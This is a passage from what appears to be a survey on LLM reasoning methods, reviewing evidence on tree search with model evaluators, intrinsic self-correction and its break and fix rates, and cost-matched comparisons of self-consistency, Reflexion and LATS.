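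The reason is that tree search uses the evaluator's scores at every step to decide what to write next, while best-of-five uses them only once, to choose among finished programs. If a wrong partial program gets a high score, tree search concentrates on that branch and may never produce the right program.

Real models fell short of this standard on database queries. Given a correct and an incorrect query, GPT-4-Turbo scored the correct one higher about 76% of the time and GPT-3.5-Turbo about 64% to 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Running each program and showing the model the result raised GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy to about 90% on queries, but only from 72.1% to 76.5% on GSM8K. A query that crashes is clearly wrong, but a program with faulty arithmetic still prints a plausible number.

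The full experiments, with GPT-3.5-Turbo as the real evaluator, gave these results. Spider is a set of database questions:

| Evaluator | Spider, best-of-five | Spider, tree search | GSM8K, best-of-five | GSM8K, tree search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 58.3% | 56.2% | 47.0% | 50.0% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, shown the program's output | 67.0% | 66.0% | 47.6% | 51.0% |
| Oracle | 71.0% | 76.2% | 64.1% | 73.0% |

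Without the program's output, both methods did worse on Spider than a single greedy answer, which scored 62.3%. The GSM8K gains look better, but tree search was tested on only 100 of the 500 problems, and none of its gains was statistically significant. Tree search was at least 10 to 20 times slower than the other methods. On Bird, a harder set of database questions, it took 263 seconds per question with the improved evaluator, compared with 18 seconds for best-of-five.

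Chen, White and colleagues then looked at the 61 cases where, with their strongest evaluators, best-of-five got the question right and tree search got it wrong. In 35 of them, the evaluator had scored a wrong program above a correct one. In the other 26, the search had stopped before finding a correct program.

The 90% threshold applies to these tasks and this generating model, and other searches may have a different one. The artificial evaluator made its mistakes at random, while a real model may repeatedly favour the same kind of error. Chen, White and colleagues also left GPT-4-Turbo out of the full experiments because of its cost, although it had chosen the correct program 93.8% of the time on GSM8K, so a strong evaluator might have made the search worthwhile there. The evaluators scored complete programs that the model had generated from each partial one. In early trials, the models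 struggled to judge unfinished programs directly, as Tree of Thoughts requires.

Evaluators make such errors even in the Game of 24. *How Far are LLMs from Real Search?* gives an example in which a model gave the top score to 6, 9 and 10, which add up to 25 but cannot be combined to make 24.

### Having the model write the search program

In *Thought of Search*, Katz and colleagues object to calling a model at every step. They instead have it write a successor function, which returns every state reachable from a given state in one legal move, and a goal test, which checks whether a state is a finished solution. An ordinary breadth-first search then uses these functions to look for a solution.

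For the Game of 24, the successor function would take a list of numbers, combine each pair with each operation and return the resulting lists. The goal test would check whether the only number left is 24. Once the code is correct, it works for every puzzle, so this approach needs only a few model calls for a set of 100 games. Tree of Thoughts needs dozens of calls per game, or thousands for the same set.

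Katz and colleagues solved every problem in four datasets this way. They compared their results with those of language-model searches on the same kinds of problems, which makes the objection hard to dismiss. But their approach depends on the code being correct. If the successor function leaves out division, for instance, even an exhaustive search will miss some solutions.

Later work runs more of the search in code. In *Successor-Generator Planning with LLM-generated Heuristics* (2025), the model also writes the function that estimates how promising a state is. As in Tree of Thoughts, the language model supplies the heuristic, but here the program can apply it to any number of states without calling the model again.

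### Problems that no program can score

Defenders of model-guided search reply that many problems lack exact rules. Hao and colleagues argue that planning through code works only in narrow domains, while RAP can also handle mathematics and logical reasoning in ordinary language. Sharon similarly argues that systems that translate a problem into a formal planning language need a well-structured domain and lose the model's ability to produce open-ended text. Critics such as Cao, Katz and colleagues (2024) acknowledge in *Automating Thought of Search* that searches that use the model to predict states gain flexibility by giving up soundness.

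This reply is convincing for a task such as planning a story, but it does not show that tree search works well there. If no program can score a partial story, the search has to rely on the model's judgement, which failed on arithmetic and database queries. In Yao and colleagues' passage-writing experiment, a simple revision loop scored slightly higher than Tree of Thoughts.

Word problems fall between these cases, because their wording is open-ended but their answers are exact. RAP beat self-consistency on GSM8K by 4.8 points with LLaMA-33B and by 0.6 points with Llama 3.1 8B. So tree search can help where code-based planning is awkward, but the gains were modest, and at least with Llama 3.1 8B the search took a lot of computation.

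The survey *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) recommends tree search mainly for tasks where the final answer can be reliably checked, such as mathematics with a numeric checker or programming with unit tests. It reports gains of 10% to 40% over a single greedy answer on these tasks. However, a single answer is a weak baseline, and a reliable check also makes repeated sampling much more effective.

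### What a suitable task looks like

Tree search suits tasks with short steps, because the model can list many of the possible moves and the program can try them without too much computation. The plan should also need few steps, unless the search can recover from bad choices. According to Sharon, existing systems tend to use wide searches with heavy pruning for short problems such as the Game of 24. For longer problems such as programming, they tend to look further ahead and use outside feedback to remove bad branches early.

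For search to help, early errors must also matter, as in the Game of 24, where most of GPT-4's chains failed at the first equation. When a model already gets 97% of word problems right, search has few early errors to correct, and each extra decision could replace a good step with a bad one.

Finally, partial solutions have to be easy to judge. In the Game of 24, this means judging only the few numbers that remain. Hamm and Ajanovic measured the game's "width", roughly the number of facts about a state that a search must consider together to make progress. The width averaged 1.74 and never exceeded 3, which puts the game among the simpler planning problems.

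An ordinary program can often search tasks with all of these features better than a language model can. Tree search with a language model helps most when the moves are clear but judging them takes knowledge that is hard to write as rules. Crosswords nearly fit this description. A program can check that the letters fit, but deciding whether a word matches its clue takes knowledge of language, and an early mistake restricts every word that crosses it.

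## Whether models can correct themselves without feedback

Tree search with a language model goes wrong when the model misjudges partial solutions. Revising a finished answer depends on the same kind of judgement, since a model that cannot tell its right answers from its wrong ones may rewrite both. Self-Refine had barely improved mathematics scores for this reason. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) criticised self-correction more broadly in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*. They defined intrinsic self-correction as a model revising its answer without external feedback such as test results or an answer key. They asked why a model that can correct its own answer would not give the better answer in the first place.

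### Taking away the answer key

Huang and colleagues used three prompts in turn to have the model solve a problem, review its solution, and answer again in light of the review. One round of correction takes three calls in total, and two rounds take five. They tested GPT-3.5 on all of GSM8K and on CommonSenseQA, a set of everyday-knowledge questions with five options each. They tested other models on 200 questions from each set. For HotpotQA, they used the same 100 questions as the Reflexion experiments, but the models had to answer from memory.

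They first followed earlier studies in using oracle labels, so the loop stopped as soon as an answer matched the key. They then removed the labels and left the model to decide whether to keep its answer:

| Model and benchmark | First answer | Up to two rounds, with oracle labels | One round, no labels | Two rounds, no labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
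| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 38.1% | 41.8% |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0% | 29.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 79.5% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0% | 59.0% | 49.0% | 43.0% |

The largest gain with oracle labels was GPT-3.5's on CommonSenseQA, and random guessing would achieve about the same. Once the program rejects a wrong first answer, four options remain, so two different random guesses would include the right one half the time. Guessing would therefore fix half of the 24.2% of questions that GPT-3.5 got wrong and raise its score to 87.9%.

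GPT-3.5 sometimes corrected itself. In one GSM8K problem, Christina invites 16 guests and needs 0.75 gift bags per invited guest, because a quarter of them won't come. Each bag costs $2. GPT-3.5 first allowed for the absent guests twice and answered $18, then changed its answer to the correct $24. In another problem, Terry eats two yogurts a day, and four yogurts cost $5. GPT-3.5 correctly answered that 30 days of yogurt cost $75, but then wrote that it had made a mistake and changed its answer to a wrong one.

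On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 kept its first answer 74.7% of the time. When it changed an answer, it was more likely to make a right answer wrong than to fix a wrong one. Accuracy fell more on CommonSenseQA, probably because its wrong options are often loosely related to the question, so a model looking for a problem can find a reason to switch. Huang and colleagues' general explanation is that asking for a review adds no information about the question. If the first prompt was good, the extra text can only distract the model from the answer it would otherwise give.

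Some of the samples were small. GPT-4's drop on GSM8K from 95.5% to 89.0% is a net loss of 13 questions out of 200. But the other two models' scores on GSM8K also fell. After two rounds of review, GPT-4-Turbo went from 91.5% to 90.0% and Meta's Llama 2 from 62.0% to 36.5%. Huang and colleagues also tried two other review prompts. The wording affected the scores, which after two rounds ranged from 90.0% to 91.0% for GPT-4-Turbo and from 30.5% to 41.5% for Llama 2, but no version beat the first answers.

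"Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet" limits its conclusion to reasoning. A model can often detect when a reply is offensive or has the wrong tone, so revision may still improve style or safety.

### Debate and clearer first prompts

Huang and colleagues had two other objections to earlier work. One concerned multi-agent debate, in which several copies of a model answer a question, read each other's answers and revise their own. The researchers ran a published version with three copies of GPT-3.5 on all of GSM8K and compared it with a majority vote over the same number of responses. A single response scored 76.7%.

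| Responses used | Majority vote | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 82.5% | |
| 6 | 85.3% | 83.2% |
| 9 | 88.2% | 83.0% |

Debate scored higher than a single answer, but a second round of discussion didn't improve the result, whereas adding three more votes raised the score by 2.9 points. Huang and colleagues concluded that debate is better understood as a kind of vote in which the models reach agreement by reading each other's answers instead of counting them.

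The other objection concerned Self-Refine's task of writing a text with 20 to 30 given words. The original drafting prompt did not clearly say that the text had to include all of them, while the feedback prompt asked the model to look for missing ones. With these prompts, revision raised GPT-3.5's score from 53.0 to 61.1, using seven calls in total. When Huang and colleagues explicitly told the model to use every word, its first drafts scored 81.8 with a single call. Running Self-Refine's loop on these drafts lowered the score to 75.1.

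### When a revision raises accuracy

Whether revision helps depends on three numbers. Let $a$ be the accuracy of the first answers, $c$ the share of right answers that the revision breaks, and $f$ the share of wrong answers that it fixes. The new accuracy is

$$a'=a(1-c)+(1-a)f$$

The first term counts the right answers that survive and the second counts the wrong answers that the model fixes. Accuracy rises only if the second group gains more than the first one loses, which means

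$$\frac{f}{c}>\frac{a}{1-a}$$

Suppose that when a model reviews its answers, it spoils 5% of the right ones and fixes 30% of the wrong ones. If it starts at 50% accuracy, it loses 2.5 points and gains 15, so its accuracy rises to 62.5%. If it starts at 90%, it loses 4.5 points and gains only 3, so its accuracy falls to 88.5%. The model reviews equally well in both cases, but in the second it has more right answers to spoil and fewer wrong ones to fix.

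The more accurate a model is to begin with, the larger $f$ must be relative to $c$. At 75% accuracy, $f$ must be more than 3 times $c$, and at 95%, more than 19 times. Reitich (2026) points out in *Correction and Corruption* that a model starting at 95% cannot gain if it breaks more than one in 19 of its right answers, even if it fixes every wrong one.

Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, used the same formula and measured both rates for many open models. For example, Llama 3.1 8B fixed 35% of its wrong answers on GSM8K and broke 19% of its right ones. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, the larger Llama 3.1 70B also fixed 35% of its wrong answers but broke only 5% of its right ones. Yet the small model's accuracy rose by 25.5 points and the large one's fell by 1.1, because the small model had started at 17% and the large one at 89%.

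If $c$ and $f$ stay the same in every round, applying the formula repeatedly gives the accuracy after $t$ rounds:

$$a_t=a^*+(1-c-f)^t(a_0-a^*),\qquad a^*=\frac{f}{f+c}$$

As long as $c+f$ is between 0 and 1, the second term shrinks with every round, and accuracy approaches $a^*$ from either side. For $c=5\%$ and $f=30\%$, the limit is 85.7%:

| Rounds of revision | Starting at 50% | Starting at 90% |
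|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 90.0% |
| 1 | 62.5% | 88.5% |
| 2 | 70.6% | 87.5% |
| 3 | 75.9% | 86.9% |
| 5 | 81.6% | 86.2% |
| Limit | 85.7% | 85.7% |

Oracle labels set $c$ to zero, since the program never lets the model revise a right answer. The share of questions still wrong after $t$ rounds is then $(1-a_0)(1-f)^t$, which is the same arithmetic as pass@k, so accuracy approaches 100% for any $f$ above zero. This happens even if the model's reviews are worthless, provided that each new attempt has some chance of being right.

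Reitich also applied this accounting to Huang and colleagues' GSM8K results for GPT-4. In the first round without labels, right answers fell from 191 to 183 out of 200. Nine answers had been wrong at the start, so GPT-4 could have fixed anywhere from none to all of them, and it must have broken between 8 and 17 right answers, or roughly 4% to 9%. With oracle labels, the count rose to 195. That procedure cannot break right answers, so it must have fixed exactly four wrong ones.

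### Testing the assumption of constant rates

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, derived the formula for repeated rounds and tested it on eight models and eight benchmarks. They estimated the two rates from a single round and used them to predict accuracy over five rounds. The predictions closely matched the measured accuracy, and for Llama 3 8B the rates hardly changed from round to round. When they gave this model sets of first answers ranging from 0% to 100% correct, its accuracy ended up at about the same level each time.

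Their set-up favoured constant rates, though. In each round, the prompt contained only the question and the model's latest answer, so nothing in it indicated which round it was. Self-Refine, by contrast, adds every earlier draft to the prompt.

Even without a growing history, the overall fix rate can fall because the model tends to fix the easiest mistakes first. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of fixing each of half its wrong answers and no chance of fixing the others. It fixes 30% in the first round. Ignoring any correct answers it makes wrong, it fixes only 17% of the remaining ones in the second, because most of those are ones it can't fix.

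*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) found that DeepSeek's correction rate levelled off at 20% after the first round, while GPT-3.5's rose to 68% by the third and Claude's to 61%. If DeepSeek had kept fixing 20% of its remaining errors each round without undoing any fixes, it would have corrected about 49% in three rounds. The paper's explanation is that stronger models make fewer but deeper mistakes. Calculation slips made up 62% of GPT-3.5's errors and 22% of DeepSeek's. More of DeepSeek's errors came from setting up the problem wrongly, which models seldom fix when they review their work. If this holds generally, strong models have more right answers to lose and make errors that are harder to fix.

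The rates also depend on the task and the prompt. On arithmetic problems of varying complexity, Reitich could predict the accuracy of a new sample from rates measured on an earlier one, but the predictions could fail when the mix of easy and hard problems changed. In a programming test, a model revised 357 programs that already worked and broke 28 of them. It broke 100 when Reitich added material written by another model to the prompt. So $c$ and $f$ are specific to a model, task and prompt, and the formula is safest for one round under the conditions in which they were measured.

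### Finding errors and fixing them

A low fix rate could mean that the model does not find its mistakes or that it cannot repair them. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors*, tested the two abilities separately. They collected 2,186 chains of thought written by Google's PaLM 2 for five tasks, such as sorting words and tracking objects that people swap. For four of the tasks, human annotators with no special expertise marked the first wrong step in each chain, and they agreed almost perfectly. A program did most of the marking for the fifth task, which involves closing brackets in the right order.

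Five models then had to name the first wrong step or report that there was none. GPT-4 did best but was right for only 52.9% of the chains. PaLM 2, which had written them, was right for at most 24.7%. Checking each step in turn did not solve the problem. Models that did so more often reported mistakes in chains that had none, probably because each extra judgement was another chance to report one.

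To test repair, Tyen and colleagues gave PaLM 2 the location of the mistake. The program kept the steps before it, had the model write a different next step, and let it continue from there. As a control, they repeated this with randomly chosen locations:

| Task | Wrong answers fixed, true location | Wrong answers fixed, random location | Right answers broken, true location | Right answers broken, random location |
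|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting words | 23.5% | 11.8% | 11.1% | 15.6% |
| Tracking objects | 43.9% | 20.4% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Logical deduction | 36.9% | 21.6% | 11.4% | 13.3% |
| Arithmetic | 18.0% | 10.6% | 0% | 8.9% |
| Closing brackets | 18.1% | 5.2% | 6.8% | 15.9% |

PaLM 2 could fix many of its mistakes once it was told where they were, but it also fixed some when given random locations, so part of the improvement came just from trying again. Even the true locations led it to change some right answers to wrong ones, because a chain of reasoning can contain a mistake and still reach the right answer. In one example, the model left "hypochlorite" out of a sorted list and then put it back in the correct place in the final answer.

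Using the same calculation as the formula above, Tyen and colleagues found that, with the rates for tracking objects, a model that starts at 50% accuracy would rise to 68.6%, and one that starts at 99% would fall to 92.8%. The second figure is uncertain because the experiment included only 45 right answers per task, and the 6.7% that became wrong were only three answers.

They simulated less reliable sources of mistake locations and found that, in most tasks, a source must be right about 60% to 70% of the time before the share of wrong answers fixed exceeds the share of right answers broken. GPT-4 fell short of that on average, and a small model they trained to find mistakes reached only 37.7% on its best task. In a later paper, *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025), models struggled to locate the error in a student's solution even when they were also shown the correct one.

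Combining several checks does not solve the problem either. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) tested loops that revised an answer if any, most or all of several checks marked it wrong. Requiring more checks to agree protected more right answers but missed more wrong ones, and under all three rules the model changed more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right.

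### Self-checking on puzzles and plans

Many people expected self-correction to work because checking a solution is often easier than finding one. A standard example is graph colouring, where the task is to colour the points of a network so that no two connected points share a colour. Finding such a colouring can take a very long search, but checking one only requires looking at each connection. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, doubted that this difference matters for a language model. They argued that if the model mostly retrieves something similar to its training data, a task that is easy to compute is not necessarily easy for the model.

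GPT-4 solved 100 problems of each of four kinds and checked its own solutions. When it rejected a solution, it was given its criticism and all its earlier attempts and tried again, for up to 15 rounds. The problems included Blocksworld and Mystery Blocksworld, which has the same rules but unfamiliar names for the actions. A separate test measured how often GPT-4 misjudged right and wrong solutions.

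| Task | Single answer | With self-checking | Right solutions that GPT-4 rejected | Wrong solutions that GPT-4 accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 20.7% | 10.4% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 95.8% | 6.5% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 15.5% | 18.6% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 97.1% | 0.5% |

In graph colouring and Mystery Blocksworld, GPT-4 rejected nearly everything, so the loop discarded correct solutions and continued until it timed out. When criticising colourings, GPT-4 often cited edges that did not exist. The exception was standard Blocksworld, where GPT-4 recognised most correct plans and self-checking raised its score by 15 points. The paper's results therefore do not support a blanket claim that self-correction fails on planning.

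Right answers in the Game of 24 were so rare that most of the answers GPT-4 accepted would be wrong, even at error rates that look tolerable. Out of 100 first answers, about 5 are right and 95 wrong. At the measured rates, GPT-4 would accept 4 of the right ones and 10 of the wrong ones. It also sometimes worked out correctly that an expression equals 24 and still marked it as incorrect.

Stechly and colleagues then replaced GPT-4's checks with a program that is always right:

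| Task | Program reports only right or wrong | Program also names the first error | 15 fresh attempts, program picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 36% | 38% | 28% |
| Graph colouring | 38% | 37% | 40% |
| Blocksworld | 60% | 87% | 68% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 10% | 8% | 9% |

Every version beat self-checking. Stechly and colleagues concluded that the content of the criticism hardly matters, since asking the same question repeatedly and letting the program pick an answer kept most of the gains. In graph colouring and Mystery Blocksworld, 15 fresh attempts did at least as well as naming the first error. In the Game of 24, 15 attempts were not enough, but 25 solved 42% of the problems, slightly more than the 38% with detailed feedback. In Blocksworld, however, naming the first error raised the score from 60% to 87%, well above the 72% from 25 fresh attempts, so GPT-4 could evidently use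 precise criticism there if it was correct.

### What counts as a fair test

Kamoi and colleagues surveyed research up to May 2024 and found no reliable evidence that prompting alone lets models correct themselves on general tasks. They traced much of the disagreement to studies that mixed up three questions: whether a model can improve its best first answer by itself, whether it can do so with outside information, and whether the final result beats other methods. Comparing the revised answer with the original can settle the first two questions, but the third requires comparison with a strong alternative that uses a similar amount of compute.

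Outside information can also make a comparison unfair. If a system searches the web only when it revises, some of the gain comes from the search, which could have helped with the first answer too. Running code doesn't raise this problem, because the results are available only after the system has written a program.

Kamoi and colleagues expected self-correction to work well where answers are easy to verify, and gave the Game of 24 as an example. Stechly and colleagues' results count against that example, at least for GPT-4, which rejected a fifth of the correct answers even though a computer can check the arithmetic with certainty. Answers that consist of separate items, such as a list of politicians born in New York, are a better example.

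They also said that a study reporting a failure should use strong prompts for the revision as well. They noted that most studies, including Huang and colleagues', had used simple prompts to ask for feedback, which left room for the reply that followed.

### The reply: neutral prompts and zero temperature

Liu, Nassereldine and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability*, argued that Huang and colleagues' main prompt caused much of the drop in accuracy. It told the model to "find problems with your answer" and then improve the answer based on those problems, which suggests that the answer is wrong. In one example, GPT-3.5 was asked where to find a snake in tall grass and correctly chose a field. When asked for problems, it wrote that snakes also live in forests and switched to "tropical forest". It kept the field when a neutral prompt asked it to verify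 whether its answer was the most appropriate one.

Liu and colleagues set two conditions for successful self-correction. The prompts should not hint that the answer is right or wrong, and the temperature should be zero so that chance does not flip the model's verdict. They tested four models on up to six benchmarks at zero temperature:

| Model | First answer | After revision, Huang and colleagues' prompt | After revision, neutral prompt |
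|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 74.8% | 69.1% | 75.9% |
| GPT-4 | 89.1% | 80.5% | 89.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 55.2% | 56.0% | 56.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73.8% | 62.1% | 74.8% |

The neutral prompt turned large losses into gains of about half a point to one point. The break and fix rates can be calculated from Liu and colleagues' counts of how many answers changed in each direction. On CommonSenseQA, with Huang and colleagues' prompt, GPT-3.5 broke 149 of its 927 right answers and fixed 32 of its 294 wrong ones. With the neutral prompt, it broke 11 and fixed 12. The break rate $c$ fell from 16.1% to 1.2%, but the fix rate $f$ also fell, from 10.9% to 4.1%. The neutral prompt helped mainly because the model changed fewer answers. At the neutral prompt's rates, the limit $f/(f+c)$ is 77.5%, so even endless revision would add less than two points to GPT-3.5's initial accuracy of 75.9%.

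The evidence that zero temperature helps is weaker. With the neutral prompt, self-correction changed GPT-3.5's CommonSenseQA score by +0.1 points at temperature 0 and −1.9 at temperature 1. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to GPT-3.5's tendency to give its verdict before its reasons, which makes the verdict more random. But the other prompt still lowered its score by 7.6 points at temperature 0, so wording mattered much more than temperature. Huang and colleagues had also tested GPT-4-Turbo and Llama 2 at temperature 0, and both models' scores still fell.

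A low starting score seems to explain GPT-4's gain from revision on 200 CommonSenseQA questions better than the temperature does. Revision added 3.5 points at temperature 0 and almost nothing at higher settings, which appears to support the temperature condition. However, GPT-4's first answers happened to be worse at temperature 0, at 81.0%, compared with 86.5% at temperature 0.3. Even the revised score of 84.5% was below the unrevised score at 0.3. When Liu and colleagues kept the 81.0% set of first answers and raised the temperature only for the revision, the gain stayed at 3 points or more until the highest setting.

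A similar doubt applies to some of their largest gains, which came from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models. With the neutral prompt, the 14-billion-weight model rose from 74.5% to 88.6% on GSM8K. But the 3-billion-weight model scored 85.2% on its first answers, so something, such as answer format, had probably lowered the larger model's initial score. Kamoi and colleagues' standard of starting from the best possible first answer is meant to rule out gains like this.

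Liu and colleagues also answered Huang and colleagues' original puzzle. They argue that reviewing an answer works like additional chain of thought, because it gives the model more reasoning to base its final answer on. In one test, GPT-3.5 answered CommonSenseQA questions without being told to reason, then reviewed its answers, giving reasons before each verdict. The review raised accuracy from 75.4% to 75.9%, the same score as a single call with a chain-of-thought prompt. This makes it plausible that a review can help, but also suggests that the model could do most of the useful reasoning the first time, with a third as many calls.

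### How much of each claim survives

The broadest test so far suggests that both papers' titles are too sweeping. Zhang tested 82 combinations of model and task, covering 29 open models, and revision lowered accuracy in 39 of them: 20 of 28 on BoolQ, 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on Corr2Cause, which tests whether a model can infer a cause from a set of correlations. Some of the other combinations improved greatly. Qwen3-Coder-30B went from 56.1% to 83.7% on Corr2Cause without outside help, which is hard to reconcile with a general claim that models cannot correct their reasoning.

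Liu and colleagues' claim that a neutral prompt brings out a universal ability to self-correct is also wrong. Zhang gave 11 models five different instructions for revising the same first answers on BoolQ, and average accuracy fell with all five. The neutral instruction reduced accuracy the least. The instructions that pushed the models hardest to switch made more additional correct answers wrong than wrong answers correct. Liu and colleagues were therefore right that leading prompts had exaggerated the losses, but a neutral prompt does not guarantee a gain.

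The starting score also matters when judging a large gain. Llama 3.1 8B's rise on GSM8K, from 17% to 43%, is the second largest that Zhang highlights, but Parashar and colleagues had measured 79.8% for the same model with an ordinary chain of thought. If revision broke correct answers and fixed wrong ones at the same rates as in Zhang's test, it would lower that 79.8% to about 72%.

Huang and colleagues' objection to oracle labels still holds, and Liu and colleagues did not use such labels in their reply. Huang and colleagues' warning against expecting a model to find its own reasoning errors also generally holds, with exceptions that depend on the model and the task. More rounds of self-correction are unlikely to change this, since *Self-Correcting Large Language Models* (2025) found that accuracy soon levels off regardless of model size or prompt. A developer can look for an exception by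 measuring $c$ and $f$ on a few hundred questions with known answers, and would need to repeat the measurement after changing the prompt or the kind of question.

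## Comparisons at equal cost

Revision may be a poor use of computation even when it fixes more answers than it breaks. Three rounds of Self-Refine take seven calls, which could instead produce seven independent solutions for a majority vote. Most of the gain from voting usually comes from the first 5 or 10 chains, so seven samples will often beat one. Comparing Self-Refine with a single chain of thought therefore cannot show whether the criticism or the extra computation raised the score. Giving the baseline as much computation as Self-Refine can separate the two effects.

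### Placing a method on a cost curve

A vote can use any number of samples, so self-consistency gives a whole curve of accuracy against cost. Mirzaei (2026), in *Sample More, Reflect Less*, found a cheap way to build it:

1. Have the model write 16 independent solutions to each question.
2. Draw $N$ of them at random and take the majority vote.
3. Record whether the vote is right and how many tokens those $N$ solutions contain.
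4. Repeat this 200 times for each of eight values of $N$ from 1 to 16, and average the results.

Suppose a method generates $c$ tokens per question, which falls between the cost $c_N$ of $N$ samples and the cost $c_M$ of the next larger number, $M$. If $A_N$ and $A_M$ are the accuracies of those two votes, a straight line between them gives the baseline's accuracy at cost $c$:

$$A(c)=A_N+\frac{c-c_N}{c_M-c_N}\,(A_M-A_N)$$

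The method is worth using only if its accuracy is higher than $A(c)$. The real curve flattens as $N$ grows, so the straight line runs slightly below it, which gives the method a small advantage.

With the smallest model Mirzaei tested, one sampled solution to a GSM8K problem took 297 tokens and was right 70.1% of the time. Three rounds of Self-Refine took 1,784 tokens and scored 72.0%. A vote over six samples took about as many tokens and scored 78.3%, 6.3 points higher than Self-Refine. Self-Refine's seven calls used only as many tokens as six solutions because critiques are usually shorter than solutions.

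### Seven strategies with shared budgets

Wang, Jain and colleagues (2024) made the same argument two years earlier in *Reasoning in Token Economies*. They compared self-consistency with Reflexion, Tree of Thoughts, multi-agent debate and three prompting methods. In the first of these prompting methods, the model plans before solving; in the second, it splits the question into easier ones; and in the third, it receives its earlier answers as hints. They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and three open models on 100 questions from each of five datasets.

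Each method could use up to 20 queries or 10,000 input and output tokens per question. For self-consistency, 20 queries meant 20 samples. Reflexion could make ten attempts with nine reflections between them. To show that the two limits can give different rankings, Wang, Jain and colleagues built a strategy that puts about four solutions into each query. It appeared to beat self-consistency when they counted queries, but never did when they counted tokens.

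Self-consistency beat Reflexion and debate on four of the five datasets and matched them on HotpotQA. Reflexion did worst of the three methods, and its accuracy often fell as its budget grew. With GPT-3.5 on HotpotQA, only the planning prompt combined with a vote overtook self-consistency.

Reflexion needs a verdict on each attempt, and GPT-4 was a poor judge of its own answers:

| Question set | Right answers that GPT-4 approved | Wrong answers that GPT-4 rejected |
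|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 99.2% | 15.6% |
| MATH, competition problems | 91.1% | 46.1% |
| TheoremQA, college-level problems | 94.5% | 23.2% |
| CommonSenseQA | 98.7% | 6.0% |
| HotpotQA | 99.4% | 2.9% |

A loop that stops when the model approves its answer would retry only about 3% of the wrong answers on HotpotQA. Reflexion beat self-consistency by a large margin when an oracle with access to the correct answers replaced GPT-4's verdicts, but self-consistency had no such access. Wang, Jain and colleagues also weighted each vote by the model's confidence in its answer, which did better than a plain vote on GSM8K and MATH but worse on the other three datasets.

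Tree of Thoughts was the exception. On the 100 Game of 24 puzzles, it did much better than independent chains when it ran on GPT-4:

| Method | Top-ranked answer right | At least one answer right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, 100 chains | 17% | 56% |
| GPT-4, Tree of Thoughts keeping five states | 74% | 76% |
| GPT-3.5, 100 chains | 4% | 46% |
| GPT-3.5, Tree of Thoughts keeping five states | 25% | 35% |

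Wang, Jain and colleagues conclude that simple sampling is better for weaker models such as GPT-3.5. Their results support this only if one right answer among the 100 counts as success. That standard is reasonable for this game, where a player can check every expression, but not for a word problem.

The search with GPT-4 cost $159.87 for the 100 games. Using GPT-3.5 as the evaluator cut the cost to $33.53 and lowered the share of games with at least one right answer only from 76% to 72%. Choosing states at random lowered that share to 4%, so the search needed an evaluator.

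These results are all single scores without error margins. Mirzaei estimates that with 100 questions, the uncertainty in the difference between two methods is plus or minus 3 to 8 points, which is larger than many of the gaps here. Chance is unlikely to explain the overall result, because the same pattern appears across five models, but the ranking on any one question set is less certain.

### Retrying programs on HumanEval

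Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024), in *AI Agents That Matter*, measured cost in dollars and tested programming, where a program can run the code. They reran the published code for Reflexion and LATS on the 164 HumanEval problems and compared them with three simple baselines. Each baseline runs the model's program on the example tests in the problem description and tries again if it fails:

- Retry asks the same model up to five times at temperature zero, which can work because its output still varies slightly.
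- Warming does the same but raises the temperature in steps to 0.5.
- Escalation starts with a cheap model and moves to more expensive ones, ending with GPT-4.

They ran each method five times with the GPT-4 version of April 2024, then repeated the experiment with the June 2023 version. The costs are for all 164 problems:

| Method | Accuracy, April 2024 | Cost | Accuracy, June 2023 | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
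| GPT-4, one answer | 89.6% | $1.93 | 86.5% | $2.94 |
| Reflexion | 87.8% | $3.90 | 80.2% | $8.29 |
| LATS | 88.0% | $134.50 | 83.5% | $360.02 |
| Retry | 92.0% | $2.51 | 88.8% | $3.95 |
| Warming | 93.2% | $2.45 | 90.6% | $3.88 |
| Escalation | 85.0% | $0.27 | 87.6% | $0.42 |

Warming cost only 52 cents more than a single answer with the newer GPT-4, because most programs passed without a retry. LATS cost 55 times as much as warming and solved fewer problems. LDB, a debugging scaffold, was the most accurate complex agent. It scored 93.3%, about the same as warming, but cost $6.36, or 2.6 times as much.

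Kapoor and colleagues found that Reflexion scored lower than a single answer on this benchmark, at 80.2% against 86.5% with the June 2023 model. Shinn and colleagues had reported that Reflexion raised the score from 80.1% to 91.0%. Kapoor and colleagues included the example tests in their single-answer prompt, which may have helped to produce a stronger first answer.

The tests may also explain part of Reflexion's disadvantage. The baselines used the example tests supplied with each problem, while Reflexion and LATS generated their own, some of which may have been wrong. The experiment is therefore better evidence against these two complete scaffolds than against reflection itself. Kapoor and colleagues also leave open whether reflection and debugging help with code, and say these techniques may prove useful on harder tasks. A single answer already solves 90% of the problems in this experiment,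 so a better method has only about 17 left to fix.

### Thirty-six paired comparisons

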